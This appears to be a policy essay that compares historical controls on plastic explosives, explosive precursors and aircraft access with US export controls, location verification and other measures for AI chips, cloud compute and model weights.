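# Explosives and aviation security as precedents for controlling AI chips, cloud compute and model weights

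## What an input control is, and the six inputs compared

An input control is a rule meant to prevent a harm by restricting something people need to cause it, instead of punishing them afterward. Governments have long applied such rules to the materials of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After a run of bombings and hijackings in the later twentieth century, they extended these controls to plastic explosives, shop-bought chemicals that people can make into explosives, and access to passenger aircraft. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of the chips that run artificial intelligence, and policy researchers have since proposed controls on rented computing power and the files that hold a trained AI model. Policies that aim to keep dangerous AI capability, or the means to build it, from spreading are called AI nonproliferation.

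Most writers on the subject take nuclear weapons as their precedent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to treat advanced AI chips as states treat enriched uranium, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws the same parallel, arguing that chips and uranium are both hard to produce and open to regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts the parallel because inspectors can count both goods and only a few producers supply them. The comparison with explosives came earlier, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which listed chemicals useful for explosives among the dual-use goods (goods with both peaceful and harmful uses) from which AI policy might learn.

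Explosives are probably also a less comfortable comparison than enriched uranium. Hardly anyone has an everyday reason to own enriched uranium, but farmers buy fertiliser and ordinary travellers board aircraft every day, and the lawful users of AI chips are more like the farmers and travellers.

### Why governments restrict inputs

The first argument for controlling inputs is that the alternatives are weak. Newman and Clarke, in *Policing Terrorism*, a 2008 manual for American police chiefs, argued that arrests cannot end terrorism any more than they have ended crime. Police make an arrest for only a tiny share of offences, and most offenders do not expect to be caught. Terrorists take more care to hide than other criminals, and someone willing to die for a cause has little to fear from prison. Newman and Clarke also warned against relying on intelligence alone, and wanted police and governments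 to protect the most likely targets and control the tools that attackers favour.

Controlling tools is a promising way to prevent attacks because attackers are selective about the tools they use. Newman and Clarke name nine properties that terrorists seem to value in a weapon, including portability, reliability and the chance of getting it past a search, and they suggest that availability matters most. Rules that make a weapon hard to get or easy to spot remove much of its appeal, and they work without anyone having to guess who the attacker will be. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Newman and Clarke arrived at it by trying to think like terrorists, and they admit that research would refine it.

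American aviation is a clearer example. In January 1969, after hijackers diverted eight airliners to Cuba that month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, set up a task force that drew up a profile of likely hijackers for use alongside metal detectors. This account comes from the timeline of the TSA, which took over airport screening after the September 2001 attacks. Four years later the FAA made airlines scan every passenger. *Outsmarting the terrorists* (Clarke and Newman, 2006), a companion book by the same two criminologists, has a chapter on hijacking as a lesson in reducing opportunity.

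The argument for controlling the inputs to AI is similar. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single copy of a finished AI model can run on fairly little hardware, so nobody could reliably find every computer running one. Criminals or hostile states might steal a copy, and legal penalties would constrain them less than they constrain a company. Rules on the use of AI would therefore miss some of the worst harms, and the paper concludes that governments must also watch how developers build the models, which means watching the inputs they use.

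An input control can fail even when officials enforce it well. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a National Academies study requested by the US Department of Homeland Security, states that restricting chemicals cannot stop every bomb-maker. One reason it gives is displacement, in which an attacker switches to another material, method or target when a rule blocks his first choice. The study also notes that the push for new rules tends to come just after a disaster, when strong emotions lead people to neglect how unlikely an event is and to overrate the measures against it. All three of the older controls began this way.

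### The attacks behind the older controls

On 21 December 1988 a bomb hidden in a radio cassette player destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground, according to the TSA. The bomb contained Semtex, a plastic explosive, which is a factory-made high explosive that can be moulded. Newman and Clarke say Semtex is popular with terrorists because it is small, light and very hard to detect. Plastic explosives of this type give off almost no vapour for a machine or a dog to pick up. In response, states agreed a treaty, the *Montreal Convention 1991* (1991), which requires them to ensure that manufacturers mix in a detection agent, a volatile chemical that makes the explosive easier to find. Marked explosive can still be sold under the treaty, which targets the kind that a person can carry through an airport unnoticed.

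Precursor chemicals pose a different problem because they are ordinary goods that can also be used to make explosives. On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh parked a rented truck in front of a federal office building in Oklahoma City. The bomb inside, made from farm fertiliser and other everyday products according to the FBI's *Terror Hits Home*, killed 168 people, including 19 young children. *How the Oklahoma City bombing forced Americans to confront a hidden threat* (DJangi, 2025) stresses that McVeigh was a home-grown extremist, not a foreign agent. He was a former soldier who had worked as a security guard, and little in his background would have alarmed a shopkeeper.

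In 2011 a Norwegian extremist obtained ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, by pretending to need it for farming. His bomb in Oslo killed eight people and injured more than 200. The European Union responded to such attacks by setting common limits on sales to the public. In the United States, Congress ordered security rules for ammonium nitrate in 2008, but the National Academies found that the government was still arguing over them almost ten years later.

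The Federal Aviation Administration's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) lists 17 attempted or completed hijackings of US airliners in 1968, 40 in 1969, 25 in 1970, 25 in 1971 and 27 in 1972. Scientific American, citing a 1986 study, gives a worldwide figure of 326 flights for the same five years. In November 1972, three men with guns and grenades seized Southern Airways Flight 49, demanded $10 million, and threatened to fly the aircraft into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to CFR Education, the teaching site of the Council on Foreign Relations, that threat led the FAA to begin screening all passengers and their cabin bags on 5 January 1973.

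Aviation security controls access to the aircraft. Passengers are not an input, and airlines want as many of them as they can get. A hijacker needs to be on board with something that frightens the crew, whether or not it works. Among the 50 incidents to April 1975 that involved a bomb or the claim of one, the Federal Aviation Administration classed only six bombs as real. Airlines therefore check everyone at the one point all passengers must pass through.

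The agency counted one airliner hijacking in 1973, down from 27 in 1972. Universal screening may not explain the whole drop, because hijackers were already failing more often. The number who reached their destination or objective fell from 33 of 40 in 1969 to 8 of 27 in 1972.

### Chips, cloud compute and model weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, computers feed the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights, which start out useless, until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model, for example to calculate an answer to a user's question, and it leaves the weights unchanged. Compute is the amount of calculation available for either job.

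An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks require. These chips descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. The largest models need thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, a warehouse-like building with its own heavy supply of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, from the American company Nvidia, would draw more than 25 megawatts. Data centres have grown quickly since, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a photograph of a nuclear-powered Amazon campus of 960 megawatts. The United States introduced its chip rules to slow the technical progress of rival states, above all in military uses, rather than in response to a bombing.

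Few AI developers own enough chips for a large project, so they rent. Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents over a network while the chips stay in the owner's building, which may be in another country. Sastry and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, most AI development took place on rented chips, and that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the rental market outside China. A firm that cannot lawfully import a chip may still be able to rent time on one abroad, but the chip's owner can cut a customer off at any moment, which a seller normally cannot do.

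A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and hardware large enough to load it can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the file, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers, so millions of people can use the model without having the file.

Training takes a great deal of compute, on chips that the developer owns or rents, and produces the weights. Inference needs the weights but much less compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving the whole public takes many more, and Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. A limit on chips or cloud rental therefore mainly constrains those who want to build a leading model or offer one to a mass market. It has much less effect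 on someone who already has the weights and wants to run a single copy. That person can also make the model less safe through further training, which takes little compute compared with the original training.

### Four tests and a fifth question

Whether a control on any of these inputs can work depends largely on four properties.

**Producer concentration** is the degree to which a few firms or states make the input. Medicine packaging shows why it matters. In response to murder by product tampering, a rare crime, manufacturers worked with regulators and consumer groups to introduce tamper-evident packs. Newman and Clarke recount that the change spread to all over-the-counter medicines in the United States. Customers didn't have to do anything because manufacturers added the safeguard at the factory.

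**Detectability** is how easily an inspector can find the input or notice it moving. Household gas has no smell of its own, so suppliers add one that lets people notice a leak without equipment.

**Volume of legitimate use** is the amount of lawful activity that depends on the input. Kitchen knives, for example, are sometimes used in stabbings, but nearly every household owns several. When lawful use is heavy, a restriction disrupts many people, and a purchase intended for harm is hard to distinguish from the rest.

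**Ease of substitution** is how readily someone who cannot get the input can use something else instead. Controlling an input achieves little if a good substitute is easy to get. For bombs, the National Academies expected a blocked buyer to try a different chemical, then perhaps a commercial explosive, or to switch to another kind of attack.

The usual case for controlling compute rests on a slightly different list. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits regulation because it is detectable, its owner can exclude other people from it, officials can measure it, and very few companies supply it. Those properties affect whether a government can control chips. Legitimate use and substitution have more to do with what burdens the control would impose and how much it would achieve, and the explosives record is far more informative on those questions. Sastry and colleagues discuss legitimate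 use and substitution among the risks of their proposal, and advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

The ratings below are rough. For compute and weights they start from the scores that Sastry and colleagues gave.

| Input | Producer concentration | Detectability | Legitimate use | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic explosives | High | Low unless marked | Limited, much of it military | Easy: other explosives |
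| Precursor chemicals | Low at the point of sale | Low among ordinary purchases | Very large | Easy: other chemicals |
| Access to aircraft | High: all boarding is at airports | High for metal weapons at a checkpoint | Very large | Possible: other targets |
| AI chips | Very high | High in big clusters, low singly | Very large | Hard for leading models, easier for small ones |
| Cloud compute | High | Provider sees the account, less often the purpose | Very large | Possible: another provider, or owned chips |
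| Model weights | High for leading models | Low | Large | Depends on what others publish |

Model weights differ from physical inputs because they can be copied. A sack of fertiliser, a chip and an aircraft seat can each be in only one place, so if the police seize the fertiliser, the bomb-maker no longer has it. Recovering a stolen file doesn't show that no copies remain. Sastry and colleagues score trained models high on concentration of supply and low on detectability. Copying makes the low detectability matter more, because one stolen file can supply any number of people who could never have trained the model themselves.

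Bomb-making instructions can be copied as easily as model weights, and the National Academies found them easy to obtain online. The older controls could still work because anyone with the instructions also needed the materials. A person who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

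## Producer concentration: plastic explosives and AI chips

A government can try to control a product by regulating the people who make, sell or use it. Makers are the easiest to regulate when there are few of them. Inspectors can visit ten factories, and ten companies with lawyers, records and reputations to protect will mostly obey a rule. A factory adds a detection agent to plastic explosive once, and that safeguard then applies to whoever later buys or steals the explosive, without officials having to vet them.

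Rules of this kind have two weaknesses. They do not affect goods that left the factory before the rules took effect. They also depend on the factory's home government, which may want to supply a customer that other countries fear. Both problems appear in the history of Semtex.

### The duties in the marking treaty

After the Lockerbie bombing, states agreed the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), which is administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Its main duty falls in practice on states that have factories, because Article II requires every member state to prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives in its territory.

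Article III also requires members to stop unmarked explosives from moving into or out of their territory. A factory in a country outside the treaty could still make them, but would lose its lawful civilian customers in every member state. Article IV covers explosives that already existed when a state joined. The state must control who holds and receives them, and ensure that holders use them up, mark them or destroy them within a fixed period, which is much longer for armies and police than for anyone else.

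The exemptions are fairly wide. Armed forces and police may move unmarked explosives across borders for purposes consistent with the treaty, and explosives already built into shells, mines or missiles may remain unmarked. Laboratories may keep limited quantities for research, forensic work and detection training.

Andorra shows why a small country would want a rule aimed at factories. When it joined the treaty in 2006, it declared that it had no means of effectively controlling imported explosives and promised to buy only from member states, so that the goods would already have passed a control in the country of origin or transit. Andorra was relying on other governments to police their manufacturers, which was reasonable under this treaty.

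The treaty fails if the manufacturing countries stay out. It defines a producer state as any state where plastic explosives are manufactured, and Article XIII requires each state to declare whether it is one when it joins. The treaty could take effect only after 35 states had joined, including at least five declared producers. Without the producer requirement, 35 countries with no explosives industry could have brought into force a treaty that covered no manufacturers.

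The requirement that five producer states join was easy to meet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* lists 25 states as producers, with the dates of their declarations. The first five were Norway, the Czech Republic, Spain, Slovakia and Switzerland, and all five had declared by April 1995. The treaty took force only in 1998, so the producer condition did not delay it. By then eleven producers had joined, among them the United States, Britain, France and Japan. Russia, Sweden and Australia did not declare until 2007. The condition guaranteed that the treaty would cover some factories from its first day, but not that it would cover most of them.

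### Semtex and Libya

Semtex came from a single factory complex at Semtín in Czechoslovakia, and a 1990 editorial in the Los Angeles Times called the country its sole manufacturer. Explosia, the company that makes it, says that one version was exported in large quantities, especially to Vietnam for clearing mines. By its account, Czechoslovakia barred exports to "dangerous countries" in 1981 and allowed sales only within the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. All exports stopped in 1989.

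In March 1990 President Václav Havel, a former dissident, announced that Czechoslovakia's former Communist government had sold Libya 1,000 tons of plastic explosive, which he estimated would supply terrorists for 150 years (Los Angeles Times, 1990). He said Czechoslovakia had not even profited, because the sales followed political orders from above.

The tonnage is in dispute. Explosia's *Semtex* page lists Havel's figure of 1,000 tons first among common errors about the product, and says that foreign trade companies, not the factory, handled the sales. Freezerbox's *Semtex*, a magazine article and a weaker source, gives an estimate of 690 tons shipped to Libya between 1975 and 1981 by Omnipol, the state export company. The CIA's *Terrorist Use of Semtex* quotes a statement that the factory made 100 tons a year. At that rate, 690 tons would be almost everything the factory made in seven years,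 and 1,000 tons would be more than it could have made in the eight years from 1974 to 1981. Output may have been higher in the 1970s, so this comparison doesn't settle the dispute, but on either figure Libya was a very large customer.

Havel's claim about money also needs some care. Time's *Czechoslovakia The Arms Merchants' Dilemma* reported that the new government had halted Semtex exports until the manufacturer added chemical markers. It put the country's arms exports outside the Warsaw Pact at an average of $850 million a year and described Libya as the biggest client and a long-known conduit for Czechoslovak-made arms. Even if the Semtex itself earned nothing, Prague had commercial reasons to maintain good relations with Libya.

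Eurozine's *The lives and afterlives of Cold War weapons* describes how a batch of the explosive sold to Libya in the 1970s lay unused for about a decade, then began to turn up in bombs in Northern Ireland and on the British mainland, and was apparently used in the Lockerbie bombing. Exports to Libya had ended long before. A 1990 British government answer in Hansard, the record of Parliament, passed on the Czechoslovak explanation that ordinary foreign sales had stopped in 1982, though some deliveries to East Germany and Hungary continued until 1989 under a guarantee that neither would re-export them. By the time of the Lockerbie bombing in December 1988, Czechoslovakia had restricted its exports for at least six years, but the restrictions did not affect the tons already in Libyan stores.

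A marking rule has the same limit, since a factory can't add a detection agent to explosive it sold ten years ago. Only the government of the country holding the old stock can deal with it. Libya declared itself a non-producer in October 2002, according to the Dutch database. Until Libya joined, the treaty did not oblige it to control or destroy any explosive it had left.

Concentration still mattered a great deal once the politics changed. Czechoslovakia could stop the world's supply of new Semtex with a decision about one factory, and Explosia says its own experts helped draft the treaty. Before 1989, the same concentration had let the old government send hundreds of tons to Libya with one set of orders. Having few producers gives power to whoever controls them, and that government did not want to refuse Libya.

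Explosia has argued that a manufacturer cannot influence misuse, because explosives have thousands of users and police find that thieves steal from them. This is a fair point about choosing customers, since explosives sold only to honest quarries can still be stolen. It is also the best argument for marking explosives, which doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

### Who makes AI chips

Making an AI chip usually takes several companies. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits but owns no factory for making them. A fabricator prints the circuits on discs of silicon, using lithography machines that project the pattern with light. Separate manufacturers supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. A packager then joins the processor and memory into one part and tests it.

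Sastry and colleagues describe the AI chip supply chain as highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly however much buyers offer. They say a small number of companies dominate design, advanced lithography and fabrication. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, while a market that fifty companies share equally scores 50 × 2², or 200. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

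High-bandwidth memory makes a good worked case because only three companies matter: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In 2025 SK Hynix had roughly 60% of the market and the other two had around 20% each. The index is then

60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400.

Market shares change from quarter to quarter, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The lowest score three companies can have is 3,333, when their shares are equal.

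Figures for the other stages are rougher. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70% of all contract chipmaking revenue worldwide, and its share of the most advanced work was larger. Squaring 70 gives 4,900, before adding the squares of other companies' shares. Nvidia's share of AI chips is harder to measure because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and don't sell them in the ordinary way. Estimates range from about 60% to more than 80%, depending on whether they include those chips.

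| Stage | Main companies or states | Rough share of the largest, 2025 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | 10,000 |
| Contract fabrication, all chips | TSMC, Samsung and others | 70% | At least 4,900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 60% | About 4,400 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and others | 60% or more | At least 3,600 |
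| Plastic explosives, by state | 25 declared producers | Not known | At least 400 |

The last row treats each country in the Dutch database as one company. The lowest possible score for 25 producers is 25 × 4², or 400, which assumes equal shares. The true figure was certainly higher, because some countries made far more than others, but the gap between plastic explosives and advanced chips is still wide. Semtex had one maker, but plastic explosives had makers in dozens of places, so a customer Czechoslovakia refused could look elsewhere. Customers for the most advanced chips have hardly any alternatives.

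A concentration index for ammonium nitrate would not show how well its producers could control who gets it. Fertiliser makers sell through dealers to very large numbers of farms, and the Oslo bomber got his supply by posing as a farmer. Even a company that made all the world's ammonium nitrate would have no way of knowing which buyers were lying. Concentration helps only when producers can change the product for everyone or know who their customers are. Makers of plastic explosives could change the product, and the American chip rules rely on fabricators and packagers to know their customers.

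### The American duties on fabricators and packagers

A fabricator may make only one piece of a chip that another company will assemble. It can see the design and the name on the order, but the finished product and the data centre that uses it may be several steps further down the supply chain.

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. In January 2025 it began to presume that any logic chip (one that calculates, as opposed to storing data) made on a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer is an advanced AI chip and requires an export licence, unless the factory shows otherwise (이 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presented the change as a way of helping fabricators and packagers comply.

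The fabricator could overcome the presumption in three ways. The presumption did not apply if the chip's designer had the right status with the US government. Otherwise, either the fabricator or a packager on a US list of approved companies could verify that the finished chip fell below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion. Smaller designers without official status relied mainly on these two transistor checks. The list names 24 packagers worldwide, six of them Korean, including Samsung.

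A designer can be either approved or authorised. An approved designer has applied to the Bureau and passed review by a government committee. An authorised designer has not yet passed that review but meets set criteria. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains that authorised status brought quarterly reporting and was meant to expire. After a cut-off date in April 2026, a designer would keep the status for only 180 days after applying for approval. Days before the cut-off, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed it.

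In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the system. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the two technical checks no longer help if the designer or its ultimate parent company's headquarters is in a country on several US lists of concern, which include China and Russia, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer then generally has to be approved or authorised. Fabricators and packagers must therefore check both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters. According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

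A fabricator or packager also needs a licence to ship a chip anywhere in the world if the chip meets the specification for an advanced AI chip and its designer is neither approved nor authorised. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status, because only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that the US rules favour can be authorised, and Israel is not one of them.

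The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but its details may still change, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau will take public comments for 60 days. The provisions on fabricators and packagers apply at an earlier stage of production than the rest of the rule, which covers where finished chips may go and who may rent them. These provisions require only a few dozen firms to check their design customers, so the US government can catch an unlawful order without tracing every chip to its buyer.

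### How far the comparison holds

Judged only by the number of producers, chips are better suited to control at the factory than explosives ever were. The most important firms at the stages above are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and none of those governments wants to arm the rival that the controls target, whereas Prague was willing to arm Libya. A treaty modeled on the 1991 convention might not get the five producer states it needs, at least for leading chips, because there may be fewer than five.

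The United States has not needed a treaty for its rule, because its export law also covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology or software. The Bureau kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote the rules in November. This made the controls quicker to adopt than an international agreement, but it also meant that the factories' own governments did not have to consent. 이's article is mainly about the harm that Korean fabricators and packagers expect from an American decision. The marking treaty was less of a burden on producers, because a factory could add the agent and keep its customers, whereas a fabricator under the chip rule has to turn away business. Companies and governments that lose sales have a continuing reason to ask for exceptions, and the Bureau's delay of the April cut-off suggests that Washington is willing to compromise on timing.

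The two controls also differ in what happens when a factory makes a mistake. If an explosives manufacturer sells to the wrong person, detectors can still find the marked explosive. If a chip fabricator believes a false account of who owns its customer, it supplies an ordinary, fully working chip. American officials rely on fabricators much as a marking rule relies on explosives manufacturers, but fabricators have the harder job of identifying customers. The ultimate-parent test is meant to make that job easier, but it works only if fabricators can find out who the parent is.

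Old stock is less of a worry with chips than with plastic explosives. Semtex that Libya bought in the 1970s was still as deadly in the late 1980s. A chip made before the controls will still run, but a developer trying to keep up with the leading models will need a better one within a few years. A rule imposed at the factory therefore starts to constrain users sooner with chips than with explosives, at least if they are competing with the leading developers.

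The largest difference is in who is being denied supply. The people who planted Semtex had no prospect of building a factory to replace it, and Libya bought its supply. The main target of the chip rules is China, which is building its own chip industry and can afford to lose money on it for years. Any customer TSMC must turn away could go to a Chinese fabricator instead. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which a country under controls builds a separate supply chain, among the risks of governing compute. Chip production is highly concentrated partly because everyone could buy from the best supplier, and controls take that option away from some buyers. The marking treaty covered more of the world's explosives production as more producing countries joined. If a Chinese factory caught up with TSMC, the American rule would cover a smaller share of the world's advanced chip production,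 because that factory would have no reason to apply it.

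## Detection: markers in explosives and location checks on chips

After an input leaves the factory, it passes through dealers, warehouses and sometimes thieves, and police or customs officers can stop it only if they can find it. The marking treaty made plastic explosives easier to detect by smell. For AI chips, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed location verification, meaning any method of checking where an exported chip is. Both are meant to expose hidden goods, but most location checks need some help from whoever holds the chip.

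### How a detection agent works

Sniffer dogs and vapour detectors sample the air for molecules that have evaporated from a substance, so they work poorly on substances that hardly evaporate. Vapour pressure is a measure of how readily a substance evaporates. ICAO's text of the treaty covers mouldable or flexible explosives whose high-explosive ingredient has, in pure form, a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25 °C. Ordinary air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, a billion times greater, so even in a sealed box where as much of the explosive as possible had evaporated, at most about one molecule in a billion would come from it. The share in the air of an airport hall would be far smaller.

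A detection agent has to evaporate far more readily than the explosive it marks. The treaty's technical annex lists the agents a factory may use, sets a minimum concentration by mass for each, and requires the factory to spread the agent evenly through the finished product. One agent, DMNB (2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane), has few other uses, so there are few innocent reasons for a dog or machine to detect it in a suitcase. The minimum applies at the time of manufacture, so an inspector can test compliance at the factory.

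Members can change the list without negotiating a new treaty because it sits in an annex with its own amendment procedure. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts meets at least once a year to review technical developments and recommend changes. ICAO's governing council circulates a proposal, and members have 90 days to comment. If the council then puts the amendment forward for adoption, they have another 90 days to object. If fewer than five object, the change normally takes effect 180 days later for every state that did not object, so even an uncontested change takes about a year.

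Members have changed the annex at least twice. In March 2002 they deleted one agent, ortho-mononitrotoluene. In December 2005 they raised the minimum for DMNB from 0.1 to 1.0 per cent by mass, so a one-kilogram block must now contain at least 10 grams of it instead of 1 gram. ICAO's text doesn't include the reasons, but the tenfold rise suggests that the experts had come to think the original minimum was too low for reliable detection.

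The treaty had been in force for more than seven years by then. During that time a factory could comply fully while adding only a tenth of the DMNB now required, and any explosive made that way kept the lower amount after the rule changed. A technical standard of this kind needs people whose job is to keep checking whether it works, and each improvement leaves some goods made to the weaker standard in circulation.

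### What marking cannot reach

The treaty gives members three years to deal with old unmarked explosives held by civilians, and fifteen years for those that armies and police hold outside finished weapons. For the first members, those periods ended in June 2001 and June 2013. Libya joined only in late 2002, so its army and police had until about the end of 2017. Civil war broke out there in 2011, six years before the deadline, and left no settled government to account for any unmarked explosives still in Libyan stores.

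Home-made explosives usually fall outside the treaty's definition, and someone who makes a bomb from farm or household chemicals doesn't add a detection agent anyway. A marker also helps only where somebody is checking for it. Timothy McVeigh left his truck on a public street, where no machine or dog was sampling the air, so even a marked explosive would probably have gone unnoticed. Marking helps most at places such as airports, where people and bags already pass a checkpoint.

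### Timing a chip's reply

A crate of AI chips looks and smells like other electronics, but a working chip can answer a message over a network. Ping-based location verification, which some researchers call delay-based, uses the response time to check the chip's location. Transformer's 2025 explainer *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, drawing on Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, a feature that modern AI chips already have. The server checks the proof and measures how long the reply took.

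The time sets a limit on the distance, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that going each way, so

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres.

At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a round trip of 20 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × 20 ÷ 2 = 2,000 kilometres away along the fibre. It may be much closer, since detours in the cable and delays in the equipment use up part of the time.

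Suppose a company has sold a chip for use in Singapore, and the nearest server is also there. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where traders have openly sold restricted chips, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds. A reply after 20 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may simply be slow. The remedy is to put servers closer to the chips.

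The cost depends on who provides the servers. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It adds that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so new ones may not be necessary. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips.

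Satellite positioning (GPS) is far more precise than delay-based checks, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. According to IAPS, delay-based checks are harder to falsify and precise enough to enforce export rules. Customers may also accept them more readily because they do not give an exact address.

Detectors can find a marked explosive by sensing its marker, without any action by the person carrying it. Location checks instead ping a chip and treat a late or missing reply as suspicious, and a prompt reply clears the chip. A chip can reply only if it has power, a network connection and an owner who lets it respond.

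Owners also have lawful reasons to switch a chip off. Suppose a seller tracks 100,000 chips, and in one week 1,000 of them don't respond because of repairs, storage or network faults. If another 50 don't respond because smugglers have taken them, about 95 per cent of the unresponsive chips have not been smuggled. Smugglers often move chips in large batches, though, and a whole shipment that never responds would be much easier to notice.

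A more serious weakness is that delay-based checks show little during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed the chips (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, IAPS). According to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. The method is therefore weakest when most diversion seems to happen. It might alert officials that a shipment has not arrived, but by then the chips could be in another country.

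### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available ways to check a chip's location. Feldgoise discussed the findings with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The comparison came amid chip smuggling, which one estimate puts at more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

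The study sorted the methods into five categories. An inspector can visit the site, examine chips that the customer sends in by post, or look at them over video. A company can track its equipment with inventory management tools. The fifth category, geolocation, covers GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

CSET then asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security initially accept any method that meets the four criteria.

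Avellar is more willing to use video. She writes that a remote inspection takes fewer resources than a visit, but warns that a customer could stage the scene or generate false footage with AI. She suggests using pings first and requesting a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. CSET's security test seems the better guide where a customer may be lying, but video could still help when an honest customer's chips have stopped responding because of a fault.

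The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated a method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find in each one. As a hypothetical example, a $50,000 visit that reveals 100 missing chips costs $500 per chip found, while a ping system that costs $5 million a year and reveals 20,000 costs $250 per chip found. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of the scenarios.

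That is a strong result within the model, because no combination of assumptions tested reversed the ranking. But all the scenarios came from the same modelling exercise, and none was a trial against real smugglers. A comparison per dollar also doesn't show that pings would find most of the missing chips.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations, and CSET treats physical inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicion. Feldgoise thinks location checks would help by giving investigators leads and making smugglers spend money to get round them. He thinks the extra cost would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

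Customers can also refuse to let inspectors in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, after someone blocked some of its inspections of shipments. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is also investigating. The blocked inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop future sales, but they did not show where the chips already delivered had gone.

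### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a matching bill in the House. The act would require companies to equip advanced chips for export with a way to check whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Companies would also have to report cases where the check fails or someone has tampered with it.

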